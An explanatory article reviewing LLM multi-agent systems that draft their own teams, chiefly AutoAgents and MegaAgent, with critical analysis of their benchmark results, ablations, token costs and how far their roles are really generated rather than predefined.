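# Generating LLM agents on the fly: AutoAgents, MegaAgent and the scaling of teams without predefined roles

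## What does it mean to generate agents on the fly?

Generating agents on the fly means having a large language model (LLM) choose the agents for each task and write their instructions. An LLM is a program that responds to text with more text, using patterns learned from an enormous amount of writing. An agent is an LLM run in a loop with its own instructions, context and tools, so that it can act and see the results. In 2023 researchers built many systems that join agents into teams, and in most of them people chose the members and wrote their instructions beforehand. In a smaller group of systems, a model did this instead. Some of these have since used several hundred agents on a single request.

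### From one agent to a team

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a programmer wraps it in an ordinary program that can carry out the actions the model specifies. *AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a cycle, taken from a technique called ReAct. The model writes a thought and calls a tool, such as a web search or a code interpreter. The program runs the tool and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write its next thought. The cycle ends when the agent submits a conclusion or, in the paper's experiments, after ten rounds.

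The instructions come in a prompt, the text that the model receives before it writes anything. In a team, the prompt usually includes a role, which specifies the agent's expertise, goal and constraints. The prompt, the task, the tool results and the agent's earlier reasoning must all fit into the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can process at once. Programs count this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual measure of cost is the token budget, the number of tokens a system may read and write on a task.

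One reason to use several agents is that each model's context window is limited. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for models that manage other agents, includes a reading task with more than 24 documents per question and an average length of over 200,000 tokens. If ten agents each read a few documents and report what they found, none of them has to fit all the documents in its context window. Agents can also work at the same time, whereas a single loop takes one step after another. Each agent can also have only the instructions and tools for its own job. *AutoAgents* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gave each agent only some of the available tools, on the grounds that too many tools confuse its decisions.

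Agents in a team have to brief each other, wait for each other and read each other's messages. The extra turns, tokens and time this takes, compared with one agent on the same task, are called coordination overhead. Self-consistency is an alternative that takes relatively little compute and no coordination. It samples several answers from one model and picks the most common one. Beating a single answer from a single model is weak evidence in favor of a team, because the team has usually used far more tokens.

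### A software company with five fixed roles

MetaGPT is the best-known hand-built team, one whose roles and order of work people wrote in advance. Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) modelled it on a software company, with a Product Manager, an Architect, a Project Manager, an Engineer and a QA Engineer, who does the testing. They wrote a name, profile, goal and constraints for each role and assigned abilities by role, so the Product Manager can search the web and the Engineer can run code.

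The five roles follow a standard operating procedure (SOP), a fixed description of who does what, in which order, and what each hands on. In MetaGPT the Product Manager turns the user's request into a requirements document. The Architect uses this document to derive a list of files, data structures and interface definitions. The Project Manager splits the work into tasks, the Engineer writes the code, and the QA Engineer writes tests for it. The agents communicate by posting documents in a set format to a shared pool, not by chatting. Each agent subscribes to the documents it needs and starts only when all of them have arrived. Hong and colleagues feared that free conversation would distort information as it passed from agent to agent, as in the game of Chinese whispers.

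They also tested whether the roles matter, on two programming tasks. With the Engineer alone, the code scored 1.0 on a scale from 1 (does not work) to 4 (flawless), and people had to correct it ten times. With the Product Manager, Architect and Project Manager added, it scored 4.0 and needed 2.5 corrections on average, while the cost rose from $0.92 to $1.39. Two tasks is a tiny sample. The full team also followed a longer procedure than the Engineer alone, so the improvement may have come from the planning documents rather than the separate agents. One agent that wrote all the documents in turn might have done as well.

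Systems that follow a fixed procedure are relatively easy to control and analyse, since anyone can read the SOP before the first agent starts. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this advantage even as they argue for a looser approach.

The first complaint against it is that the roles suit one kind of task. *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) describes MetaGPT's protocols as tailored to a specific domain, and Hong and colleagues reported that the system could not fully handle user-interface work because they had not yet added agents for it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), whose *MegaAgent* system lets agents recruit further agents, asked MetaGPT for a set of national policies and got back a Python program. This test is somewhat unfair to a simulated software company, but it does show the problem, because every path through MetaGPT's SOP ends in code.

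The second complaint, from Wang and colleagues, is that nobody can write SOPs by hand for a system of thousands of agents. Their own largest run used about 590. A programmer can quickly make 590 copies of one agent from a template, but writing hundreds of different job descriptions, each with the right collaborators and the right files to pass on, does not scale. The complaint therefore applies only to tasks that need hundreds of different agents, and five were enough for MetaGPT's purposes.

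### Invented personas and recruited experts

Several papers from 2023 let the model choose which agents a task needs. *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, July 2023) describes the simplest version, Solo Performance Prompting, in which one model plays every role. The prompt instructs the model to list the participants a task needs, have them share what they know, and then have a leader called "AI Assistant" draft an answer and revise it until the others are satisfied. One task was to write a story that mentions, among other things, the last song on singer Jay Chou's second album. The model created a participant called "Jay Chou Fan", which supplied the song's title and later checked that the story included it.

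The fan persona gave the model no new knowledge and only helped it recall what it already knew. The personas are also not a team in the full sense, since they share one context and have no tools. The method still helped GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to a degree. Its stories built around ten trivia questions contained 84.7% of the right answers, compared with 77.0% with a plain prompt. On logic puzzles its score rose from 57.7% to 68.3%, but asking it to reason step by step already produced 65.8%, so most of that gain did not require personas. Two weaker models, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama2-13b-chat, did not show the benefit.

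AgentVerse, from August 2023, turned the personas into separate agents. One agent, the recruiter, reads the goal and writes descriptions of the experts to recruit, and the program starts one agent from each description. The experts discuss what to do and carry it out, and then an evaluator compares the result with the goal. AgentVerse also introduced feedback to the recruiter. If the result falls short, the recruiter receives the evaluator's criticism and can change the group of experts before the next round.

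On ten tasks that each needed at least two tools, AgentVerse groups completed nine and a single ReAct agent completed three, though Chen and colleagues wrote the tasks and marked the answers themselves. But with GPT-3.5-Turbo, a group scored below a single agent inside the same framework on two of three tests. About a tenth of the errors on school mathematics arose when an agent that had the right answer accepted another agent's wrong criticism. The researchers therefore allowed only two agents for mathematics and used four for tasks such as coding. They chose these numbers by hand and said they were looking for a way to automate the choice.

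Later in 2023 AutoAgents replaced the lone recruiter with a planner and two critics who discuss the line-up before any work begins.

### One board game, two teams

Suppose a user wants a program that plays Gobang, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a grid and the first to get five in a row wins.

MetaGPT defines its team before the request arrives. For a Gobang game, the Product Manager writes down what players will want, the Architect decides on the files and how they fit together, and the Project Manager turns the files into a task list. The Engineer then writes the code, and the QA Engineer tests it. The same roles would produce different documents for an invoicing tool.

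In MegaAgent the user gives a prompt to one agent, Bob, who "leads" a software club and has to recruit employees by writing a prompt for each. Wang and colleagues print what the model came up with:

- Bob himself lists the features of the game in a file.
- Alice turns the features into rules and user interactions.
- Carol writes the computer opponent, working from Alice's design.
- David writes the game logic, also from Alice's design.
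- Eve joins Carol's and David's code into one program that runs.

This is a generated team because a model decided its roles, size and instructions for the task at hand. It has a specialist for the computer opponent, which MetaGPT's company lacks. Carol and David both depend only on Alice, so they can work in parallel. The list is also an SOP, written by a model for a single use, with an order of work and named files to hand over.

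Wang and colleagues also wrote an SOP for the same game by hand, and its roles closely match the generated ones. It has a boss, a designer, three programmers with a file each, and a tester, the only role obviously missing from the generated list. For a familiar kind of job, then, the model saved someone the work of writing the prompts but did not find a new way to organise the team's work. This is perhaps unsurprising, given how much text about software teams is in a model's training data.

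In their trial, the generated team delivered a playable game at the first attempt, while MetaGPT failed three times to produce a computer opponent that could make a move, and once built tic-tac-toe instead. The trial covered only one game, and the designers of one of the two systems ran it.

### What a system can leave open

The 2023 systems left different things open, and later ones went further. Two from 2026 need a word of introduction.

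*Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026) uses a meta-agent, the field's term for a model that designs agents or whole teams, usually before they start work. To complete Python functions, the meta-agent designed a chain of four agents: one to analyse the specification, one to choose a strategy, one to write the code and one to check it. It also specified what each agent had to receive and deliver.

The agent swarms that Gao and colleagues test are not fully designed before the task starts. An orchestrator agent divides the task, creates sub-agents as it goes along, and combines the results. Creating a sub-agent while the task is running is called spawning.

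The table shows six things a system can leave open and when each is settled. "Domain" means people settled it in advance, for one kind of work or for all kinds. "Task" means a model settles it after reading the task and before the work starts. "During" means a model can settle or change it while the work is under way.

| System | Roles | Number of agents | Plan | Who talks to whom | Tools | Underlying model |
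|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Domain | Domain | Domain for the stages, task for the list of files | Domain | Domain | Domain |
| Solo Performance Prompting | Task | Task (personas, one model) | Domain | Domain | None | Domain |
| AgentVerse | During, after each evaluation | Domain | Domain for the four stages, during for sub-tasks | Domain | Domain | Domain |
| AutoAgents | Task | Task | Task, with changes during | Domain for the leader, task for who shares a step | Task, from a fixed set | Domain |
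| MegaAgent | During | During | During | Domain for the hierarchy, during for collaborators | Domain | Domain |
| Meta-Agent | Task, redesigned if the plan proves faulty | Task | Task | Task | Task | Domain |
| Agent swarm in SwarmBench | During | During | During | Domain | During, from a fixed set | During, from a fixed pool |

These systems are hard to rank from rigid to free. AgentVerse can replace its experts partway through a task but can't set how many it has, while AutoAgents sets the number but drafts its team before the work begins. Designers first handed over the writing of roles, probably because a role is only a paragraph of text, which a model can write as easily as a person can. They handed over the choice of underlying model last, and even in the swarm, the orchestrator picks from a pool of models that people assembled and described.

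No row of the table reads "during" in every column, so "without predefined procedures" is a matter of degree. Solo Performance Prompting relies on two worked examples, carefully written in advance. AutoAgents has four permanent agents that draft and supervise the temporary ones. Wang and colleagues, whose title describes a system without predefined SOPs, state that they wrote the initial prompt and the tool descriptions by hand. The prompt contains a sample job description for a novelist, requires every task to be specific and indivisible, and includes a warning to Bob that "every employee is lazy" and will do only what the prompt spells out. The surrounding program also sets who supervises whom and stops ordinary agents from talking to anyone outside their own group.

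The label is used loosely in the literature too. In their comparison of systems, Wang and colleagues describe AgentVerse as having no predefined SOP. Yet every AgentVerse task goes through the same four stages in the same order, and its designers chose the number of agents. If an SOP specifies who does what and in which order, AgentVerse lets a model choose the roles but still fixes the order in advance.

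## How does AutoAgents draft a team for a task?

AutoAgents, like AgentVerse, takes every task through a fixed sequence of stages. In the drafting stage, a permanent agent called the Planner writes a list of new agents and a plan of work, and two permanent observers criticise both. In the execution stage, the new agents carry out the plan under a fourth permanent agent. Chen and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version in 2024 at IJCAI, a large AI conference. They ran the experiments on GPT-4-0613, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so the scores reflect what helped a model of that time.

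### A planner and two critics

The Planner reads the task and writes a first draft of the team and the plan. The plan is a numbered list of steps. Each step names the agents responsible, the input they need and the output they should produce. The Planner's prompt asks for one clear job per agent and forbids roles that duplicate each other. Then a loop begins:

1. The Agent Observer checks the team. It looks for incomplete descriptions, agents that don't suit the task, and roles that are missing or redundant.
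2. The Planner revises the team.
3. The Plan Observer checks that every step has an agent, that each step's output matches the next step's input, and that the steps together complete the task.
4. The Planner revises the plan.

The loop ends when the observers have no more suggestions or after three rounds. A literal reading of the algorithm allows up to thirteen model calls before work on the task starts, with one for the first draft and four in each round.

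The observers run on the same GPT-4 as the Planner, with different prompts. *AgentInit* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a weakness of such loops, because LLMs tend to judge their own output leniently and so leave redundant or poor agents in the team.

### What the Planner writes for each agent

Chen and colleagues define an agent as a set of four things, A = {P, D, T, S}:

- P is the prompt, which sets out the agent's role.
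- D is a longer description of the agent's expertise, which also helps in writing and checking the plan.
- T is the toolset, which the Planner picks from a fixed list. It can be empty.
- S is a set of suggestions for the current task, such as what to extract from earlier results and what form the output should take.

The Planner writes all this as a short structured record and assembles the prompt according to a fixed pattern. Two agents with the same tools therefore both use the same GPT-4 and differ only in the text placed before the task. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation and hope later systems will give agents real expert knowledge.

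The longer descriptions may not help. Wang and colleagues, who devised Solo Performance Prompting, tried adding a written profile for each persona. Scores fell from 79.9% to 79.1% on trivia stories with five questions, and from 84.7% to 83.0% on those with ten. They concluded that a specific name such as "Film Expert" is probably enough. However, their personas shared one context, whereas an agent in AutoAgents has to work from its own prompt.

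### Carrying out the plan

The Action Observer leads the execution stage. For each step, it reads what the team has done so far, chooses what to do next, and assigns the work to the responsible agents along with any facts they need.

If a step belongs to one agent, that agent works by self-refinement. It thinks about the step, plans how to do it, and carries out the first part. The program then adds the result to the agent's prompt as completed work and calls the model again. This continues until the agent submits a final output or reaches the limit of five rounds. In one of the paper's examples, a programmer agent writes an outline of a game in plain language and turns it into Python code on the next call.

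If a step belongs to several agents, they take turns in a fixed order, a process Chen and colleagues call collaborative refinement. Agent A goes first, agent B receives A's result as completed work and continues, and then A goes again. They stop when they agree or after five rounds.

All of this produces a lot of text, and the context window can't hold everything. AutoAgents therefore has three kinds of memory:

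- Short-term memory holds everything that agents write while they work on one step.
- Long-term memory holds the results of all finished steps.
- Dynamic memory is an extract from long-term memory, which the Action Observer prepares for the next step.

A story about *How to Train Your Dragon* shows how the extract grows. The Planner created four historians (of sports, mountaineering, film and exploration) to answer five trivia questions, and a Story Weaver to write the story. Before the first step there was nothing to extract, so the Action Observer only repeated details from the questions. Before the last step, it gave the Story Weaver all five answers without the historians' working.

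The plan printed in the same example ends with the Story Weaver, but the Planner's prompt requires every plan to end with a step for a "Language Expert", who answers the user's original question. The Plan Observer's prompt tells it to check for this step. Either both agents failed to apply the rule, or the example comes from an earlier version of the prompts.

### A story about the Lion King

The paper shows one trivia story task from start to finish. The user asks for a short story about *The Lion King* that includes the answers to five questions, such as what date Neil Armstrong first set foot on the Moon and whose secretary Della Street was. The Planner drafts three agents and a four-step plan.

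In the first step, a Historical Facts Expert answers all five questions and points out a typing error in one of them. In the second, a Storytelling Expert writes the story, in which the baboon Rafiki tells the young lion Simba about the human world. In the third, the Language Expert reviews the story, finds nothing to change and prints it again. In the fourth, the compulsory final step, the Language Expert does the same, so the story is printed a third time.

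Chen and colleagues present the repeated checks as a guarantee of accuracy. In this run, the checks added cost without improving the score, because the test counts how many correct answers appear in the story and the team had all five after the first step.

Answering the questions before writing the story was probably the useful part. A single model could do the same if its prompt asked for the answers first, but the paper doesn't test this. Its step-by-step baseline, which did worse than a plain prompt, asked for a plan and then a story, and a model can plan a story without working out the answers.

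A second example, about the film *Zootopia*, is meant to show how agents improve a text by taking turns. A Zootopia Expert submits a long description of the city followed by a story. A Historical Expert then removes the description and leaves the story unchanged.

### Tetris with and without the observers

The paper's main example of the observers' effect is a request for a Tetris game in Python. The Planner created only programmers when it worked alone, but with the observers' criticism it added a game design expert, a user interface expert and a tester.

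In the larger team, the design expert wrote down the rules of the game and the interface expert designed what the player sees. The programmers worked from these documents, and a debugging expert tested the result. Chen and colleagues call this team more comprehensive and closer to how people develop games.

That is true, but it concerns only the choice of agents. The AutoAgents paper does not report whether the programmers alone would have produced a worse game. Tetris is a small, very well-known program, so GPT-4 may not have needed a design document to write it. The example does show that the observers can change a draft substantially, and that they move it towards the usual roles in a software company.

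### Results on open-ended questions

In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues compared AutoAgents' answers with those of single models on 80 open-ended questions from MT-bench, which covers areas such as common sense and coding. FairEval, an automatic judge that uses an LLM, rated AutoAgents above GPT-4 on 76.3% of the questions. Human volunteers preferred AutoAgents in 62.5% of the comparisons they rated. Against two weaker models, ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, AutoAgents won 96.3% of the comparisons judged by FairEval and 75% of those judged by the volunteers.

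The automatic judge rated AutoAgents higher than people did in every comparison, by 14 to 21 points. The human figure deserves more weight, but it also has a problem, because the volunteers were asked to rate the level of detail as well as helpfulness, relevance and accuracy, and a team in which each member adds material will tend to produce more detail. On a question about vaccines, AutoAgents created an immunologist, a public health expert and a language expert, and their answer was clearly longer than GPT-4's.

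### Results on trivia stories

The second experiment used the trivia task that Wang and colleagues built for Solo Performance Prompting, with 100 stories covering five questions each and 100 covering ten. A program searches each story for the correct answers, so the quality of the writing doesn't affect the score.

Tian and colleagues later repeated the task with DeepSeek-V3, a newer model. The table shows both sets of results. It includes Self-Refine, a method Wang and colleagues had tested with GPT-4, in which one model criticises its own answer and rewrites it.

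| Method | GPT-4, five questions | GPT-4, ten questions | DeepSeek-V3, five questions | DeepSeek-V3, ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 74.6% | 77.0% | 74.2% | 79.4% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 67.1% | 68.5% | 75.4% | 79.5% |
| Self-Refine | 73.9% | 76.9% | 78.8% | 81.5% |
| Solo Performance Prompting | 79.9% | 84.7% | 69.0% | 65.2% |
| AutoAgents | 82.0% | 85.3% | 78.6% | 80.0% |

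With GPT-4, AutoAgents beat the plain prompt by large margins, 7.4 points with five questions and 8.3 with ten. Its lead over Solo Performance Prompting is much less secure, at 0.6 points with ten questions, or six answers in a thousand. Solo Performance Prompting's 84.7% is an average of two settings, and the better one scored 85.2%, one answer behind AutoAgents.

With five questions, AutoAgents leads by 2.1 points, or about ten answers in 500. Wang and colleagues ran the plain prompt three times under identical conditions and got 75.6%, 74.4% and 73.1%, so a difference of this size can arise by chance. Their own method varied less, from 79.8% to 80.8%, so a small real advantage for AutoAgents is plausible.

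Another reason for caution is that the baseline scores in the AutoAgents paper match, to the decimal, the averages that Wang and colleagues published. Chen and colleagues seem to have copied these scores instead of running the baselines again. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 through an interface dating from March 2023, so AutoAgents and the baselines may have run on different versions of the model. Chen and colleagues also claim that their tables show AutoAgents to be superior to AgentVerse, but neither table of results includes AgentVerse.

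The large gain on ten questions did not carry over to DeepSeek-V3. With that model, AutoAgents beat the plain prompt by 4.4 points on five questions but by only 0.6 on ten. Self-Refine, which uses no team, did slightly better than AutoAgents in both cases. The test covered only part of AutoAgents, because Tian and colleagues used it to draft the teams but ran them in another framework. They were also promoting a rival system.

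None of these comparisons gives the single model the same token budget as the team. In Tian and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5-72B on six standard benchmarks, teams drafted by AutoAgents used about 23 times as many input tokens as a plain prompt and about six times as many output tokens. The teams' average score was 90.1, compared with 88.1 for the plain prompt.

### How much do the observers add?

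Chen and colleagues also ran an ablation, which removes one component at a time to see how much each contributes. They used only the last 20 trivia stories, with five questions each, so one percentage point equals one answer out of 100.

The full system scored 90%. It scored 89% without dynamic memory, 88% without collaborative refinement, 87% without self-refinement and 87% without the observers. Chen and colleagues call the drop from removing the observers a "marked 3% reduction" and treat it as proof that the discussion is essential, but the drop amounts to three answers. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, since the plain prompt's score varied by 2.5 points between identical runs on five times as many questions. All four removals lowered the score, which is mild evidence that the components help, but very little evidence of which helps most.

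The comparison with plain prompting in the same table is wrong. The 20.6% improvement that the paper reports comes from comparing AutoAgents' 90% on the 20 stories with the plain prompt's 74.6% on all 100. AutoAgents scored 82% on all 100, so the 20 were easier for it and may have been easier for the plain prompt too.

*AgentInit* provides better evidence. Its Planner and observer closely follow those of AutoAgents, and Tian and colleagues tested them on six benchmarks. The average score was 90.7 with a single draft and no observer, 91.3 with three drafts and criticism in between, and 91.2 with five drafts. The criticism seems to help a little, and AutoAgents' limit of three rounds looks sensible.

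Removing agents after drafting helped more. AgentInit scores possible subsets of the drafted team for relevance to the task and for variety, and a model then picks one of the best. When Tian and colleagues skipped this step and used every drafted agent, the average fell from 91.3 to 90.2. Randomly picking as many agents as AgentInit selects gave 90.3, so making the team smaller was not enough by itself. This fits their complaint that an LLM observer leaves too many unsuitable agents in place, although the differences are only about a point.

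### What people still decide in advance

People wrote the prompts for the four permanent agents, made the Language Expert compulsory, and fixed the list of tools, the format of the plan and the limits of three and five rounds. The Planner may not invent tools, and the Agent Observer must remove any that are not on the list. According to a copy of the project's documentation on Trendshift, a site that tracks software projects, the released code worked only with search tools.

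The team is also hard to correct once work has begun. The Action Observer can add a step to the plan, but only for an agent already on the team. AutoAgents has no procedure for recruiting another expert if the task turns out to need one. The initial draft is therefore very important, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can be poor. They report that the system can still produce wrong results, suspect that badly chosen roles and plans are the cause, and call for a better method of recruiting teams. They add that AutoAgents relies heavily on GPT-4 and works poorly with some earlier models.

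Later systems let models decide more of this. *AutoAgent* (2025), a separate system from AutoAgents, includes an agent that writes new tools and debugs them until they run. In *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to choose an arrangement of agents for each question. The arrangement can stop early when the question is easy. MegaAgent removed the restriction on recruiting agents during a task.

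## How does MegaAgent recruit hundreds of agents?

In AutoAgents, only the Planner creates agents, and only before the work begins. MegaAgent gives its agents a tool to recruit others at any point in a task. An agent that recruits others becomes the head of a new group. Its recruits can do the same, so a few layers of groups are enough to reach several hundred agents.

Wang and colleagues built MegaAgent and wrote the first version of their paper on it in 2024. They published the final version, which adds further tests, in July 2025 in the Findings of ACL, a large conference on language technology. MegaAgent ran on GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, both OpenAI models from 2024, so the results show what a large team of agents could do with that year's models.

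### Recruiting with a tool

The user writes a prompt for one agent, the Boss Agent. It splits the task into sub-tasks and, for each one, writes a prompt for an admin agent to take charge of it. The program then starts an agent from each prompt.

An admin agent can do its sub-task alone or recruit helpers by calling a function named `add_agent`. The call has three parts:

- a name for the new agent
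- a short description, for the recruiter's own reference
- an initial prompt, which contains the new agent's instructions

The program creates the agent and returns its final name, which may differ from the requested one because no two agents can share a name. The recruiter then has to message the new agent, which does nothing until it receives a message.

The initial prompt is also the recruit's whole memory at the start, so the recruiter has to include the recruit's job, the exact names and jobs of everyone it may work with, and every file it may write. If the recruiter leaves out a colleague's name, the recruit cannot address that colleague.

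Recruits can also call `add_agent`. If a recruit finds its part of the job too large, it can form its own group and become that group's admin. Nobody sets the number of levels in advance. Wang and colleagues chose this hierarchy so that a growing team would not overwhelm one central agent.

### Messages within and between groups

An agent can write to its direct superior, its direct subordinates and the other members of its group. An admin belongs to two groups, the one it leads and the one it joined as a recruit, so messages between distant groups have to pass through admins. For example, if a health minister recruits citizens to comment on a draft, the citizens can write to each other and to the health minister, but they have to go through the health minister to reach the finance minister.

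An agent can send several messages in one turn, and the recipients then work in parallel. In the Gobang test, for example, one agent asked Carol for the computer opponent and David for the game logic in the same turn.

Each agent has a queue for incoming messages and is in one of three states. It is idle until a message arrives, processing while it works on the message, and in the response state when it replies. Messages that arrive while it is busy wait in the queue.

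### Shared files and limited memory

When agents work in parallel, two of them may edit the same file at once. A model needs time to rewrite a file, and another agent may have changed it by the time the new text is ready. MegaAgent handles this with Git, the program most software developers use to keep track of versions. If Carol and David both edit a design document, the steps are:

1. Carol reads the document and receives a code, called a hash, that identifies this version.
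2. David saves a change while Carol is still writing.
3. Carol submits her text with the hash of the version she read.
4. Git records her text as a change to that older version and merges it with David's. If the two changes clash, Carol has to resolve the conflict.

A global lock lets only one Git operation run at a time across the whole system. This is safe, and with a few hundred agents it probably causes little delay, because saving a file takes far less time than generating a model's reply. Merging keeps both agents' text but doesn't check whether the result makes sense. If Carol writes on page one that the board has 15 rows and David writes on page three that it has 19, Git merges both edits without reporting a conflict.

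A long run also produces more text than an agent's context window can hold. MegaAgent stores past messages in a vector database, which turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Before the agent's next turn, the program retrieves the latest messages (six in the Gobang test, ten in the larger one) and only one older message, the one closest in meaning to the newest. The agent will therefore probably not see an agreement from twenty messages ago unless it has also written it in a file.

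### Checks at three levels

Each agent keeps a checklist in its own file and must clear it before finishing. When a group is done, its admin reviews the members' checklists and results. A system-level "OS Agent" checks whether outputs have the right format. If one doesn't, the program adds an error message to the agent's memory and lets the agent try again, up to thirty times per round. A task monitor also checks that the expected files exist. When no agent has anything left to do, the monitor has the OS Agent look through all the files and either continue the work or end it.

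Most of these checks depend on a language model, which writes the checklist and works through it before another copy of the same model reviews the result. If the checklist omits something important, the reviewer may never check for it. Wang and colleagues list this among their limitations, and report that agents still sometimes make things up or break the required format.

### Scores on standard benchmarks

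Wang and colleagues first compared MegaAgent with four other multi-agent systems on short programming and mathematics problems. The strongest of the four was AutoGen, a 2023 framework in which agents solve tasks through conversation.

| Benchmark | MegaAgent | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 92.2% | 85.3% |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 93.3% | 85.9% |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics) | 93.0% | 87.8% |
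| MATH (harder mathematics) | 69.0% | 69.5% |

The MegaAgent paper concludes that its system consistently outperforms the four others on every benchmark, but AutoGen is half a point ahead on MATH. A note on the scores refers to "compared sources", so some of the figures for those four systems may come from other papers. The comparison doesn't include GPT-4o on its own, so it is impossible to tell how much of MegaAgent's 93% on HumanEval comes from the team and how much from the model.

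### Seven agents write a board game

For the Gobang test, Wang and colleagues set four criteria: the program runs without errors, the user can make a move, the computer opponent can make a move, and the game ends correctly. Only MegaAgent met all four. It took 800 seconds and cost $6.90. CAMEL, also in the table, is a framework in which two agents talk through a task. The token counts are Wang and colleagues' rough estimates.

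| System | Agents | Time | Tokens | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 2 | 180 s | under 1,000 | Runs, user can move |
| MetaGPT | 6 | 480 s | 83,000 | Runs, user can move |
| CAMEL | 2 | 1,830 s | 97,000 | None |
| AgentVerse | 4 | 1,980 s | 229,000 | None |
| MegaAgent | 7 | 800 s | 1,232,000 | All four |

Producing a finished game is a real achievement for a GPT-4o system, given that the other systems failed. AutoGen's program was incomplete and ended with a comment that it was to be continued, and CAMEL left out a file its program needed. AgentVerse rejected its own work for ten rounds in two of three trials and accepted code with many gaps in the third.

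The comparison was uneven, though, because MegaAgent used about fifteen times as many tokens as MetaGPT and five times as many as AgentVerse. AgentVerse probably also ran on an older model, since Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 where a system could not use GPT-4o, and AgentVerse's trial cost $8.07, or about $35 per million tokens, compared with $5.60 for MegaAgent.

The criteria are also easy to meet once the program works at all. An opponent that places its pieces at random would pass. The team's instructions specified a "very strong AI", but the first version of the paper describes the resulting opponent as naive.

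It is unclear whether the Gobang game needed any recruitment beyond the Boss Agent's first list. That list has five members, while the results list seven agents. A later run without the hierarchy had only five agents, so members of the first list may have recruited the other two. But according to the first version of the paper, which also lists seven agents, Wang and colleagues had switched off `add_agent` in this test "for efficiency". The evidence for large-scale recruitment therefore comes from their other test.

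### A government of 590 agents

The second task was to write policies for a whole country. The Boss Agent, "NationLeader", had to recruit ministers, who had to draft policies and test them on simulated citizens. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for budget reasons. The run took 2,991 seconds, cost $3.30 and produced 31 policies from 590 agents in three levels. *Scaling Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Qian, 2025) reports a larger collaboration, among more than a thousand agents.

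The other systems did badly. AutoGen produced an outline, CAMEL produced plans for carrying out policies instead of the policies themselves, and AgentVerse again rejected its own drafts for ten rounds. But their prompt was a single line requesting a "best detailed policy for a cutting-edge country", while MegaAgent's prompts named the files to write and requested specific laws and actions in every area of government. The difference in instructions surely explains some of the difference in output.

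One printed set of ministers shows flaws in how GPT-4o-mini organised a government. The nine ministers cover education, health, finance, economy, trade, innovation, technology, infrastructure and the environment, and each has to pass a finished document to a colleague. Starting from education, the hand-overs go to finance, economy, innovation, technology and the environment, then back to education, so the procedure has no end point. The education minister also has to work with a "MinisterTraining" who is not on the list.

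Another mistake comes from the human-written template. In the generated prompts, each minister has to write a policy file, such as `policy_education.txt` for the education minister, by following the guidelines in that same file. The run still produced policies, presumably because the ministers ignored instructions that made no sense.

The final version of the paper shows a different, neater team, with ministers for the economy, trade and finance, and a national auditor who checks and combines their work.

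### How far did the prompts ask for a crowd?

Wang and colleagues present the size of the team as a sign of autonomy, since people supplied only the initial prompts. Those prompts asked for a large team in several ways:

- They told NationLeader to cover "ALL the ministries concerning ALL the aspects of the country".
- They told it to speed up the work by adding more ministers.
- They supplied a template for a minister's prompt, with blanks for the name, job, department, files and colleagues.
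- The template included the sentence "You can recruit lots of citizens for testings", which NationLeader copied into the prompt of every minister on the printed list.

Even the built-in description of `add_agent` includes advice for recruiters to cover all the ministries and every aspect of the country. The first version of the paper prints this text in its account of the Gobang game, where it makes no sense, so Wang and colleagues evidently tuned a general tool for the policy test.

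In effect, people asked for a large team and designed its general structure, and the model set the team's size and wrote the individual job descriptions. This is still useful, because nobody had to write 590 prompts. But the test can't show that GPT-4o-mini determined how many agents the task needed, because the instructions pushed the model towards more.

### Who were the 590 agents?

The paper mentions ministers, testers and citizens but doesn't give the number of each. "Tester" and "citizen" also seem to overlap, since Wang and colleagues write of "citizen testers". A rough count of each role has to come from other figures in the paper.

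A run in which ministers could not recruit anyone had 19 agents, presumably NationLeader and 18 ministers. If the full run had the same 18 ministers, they recruited the other 571 of its 590 agents, about 32 per minister.

That is far above the limit in the prompts, which let each minister test a policy on at most five citizens. If every minister had recruited five citizens and nobody else, 590 agents would have required about 98 ministers, three times the number of policies. With one minister for each of the 31 policies, each minister would have had 18 recruits, which also exceeds the limit. Perhaps ministers recruited assistants to draft parts of a policy, found new citizens for each round of testing, or ignored the limit.

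On all three of these assumptions, more than four-fifths of the agents were at the bottom of the hierarchy. The citizens among them read a draft, listed what was missing and reported back. One citizen asked for targets for air quality, safety measures for transport and incentives for businesses to support walking and cycling. Work like this is easy to give to many agents because each can comment without waiting for the others.

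### Removing one part at a time

Wang and colleagues repeated both tests with one part of MegaAgent removed.

| Version | Gobang | National policies |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 7 agents, 800 s, all four criteria | 590 agents, 2,991 s, complete policies |
| Without hierarchy | 5 agents, 920 s, opponent cannot move | 19 agents, 450 s, incomplete policies |
| Without parallel work | 7 agents, 4,505 s, all four criteria | Over 100 agents, stopped after 14,400 s, incomplete |
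| Without monitoring | 7 agents, 300 s, game does not end correctly | 50 agents, 667 s, some unfinished items |

In the Gobang test, parallel work affected only the speed, as one would expect, but the size of the effect is odd. The game took 5.6 times as long to develop when the seven agents worked one after another, which would mean that nearly all of them were normally busy at once. Yet in the printed plan, only two agents, Carol and David, work at the same time. The sequential run may have involved more work. Wang and colleagues report one result for each version and note that LLM output is unstable, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

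Parallel work mattered much more in the policy test. With only one agent active at a time, the system had recruited more than 100 agents after four hours, and most were still planning. Wang and colleagues then stopped the run.

Monitoring took up most of the time in the full system. Without it, the game was ready in 300 seconds instead of 800, but had a fault in how it ended. The extra time seems reasonable for a working game.

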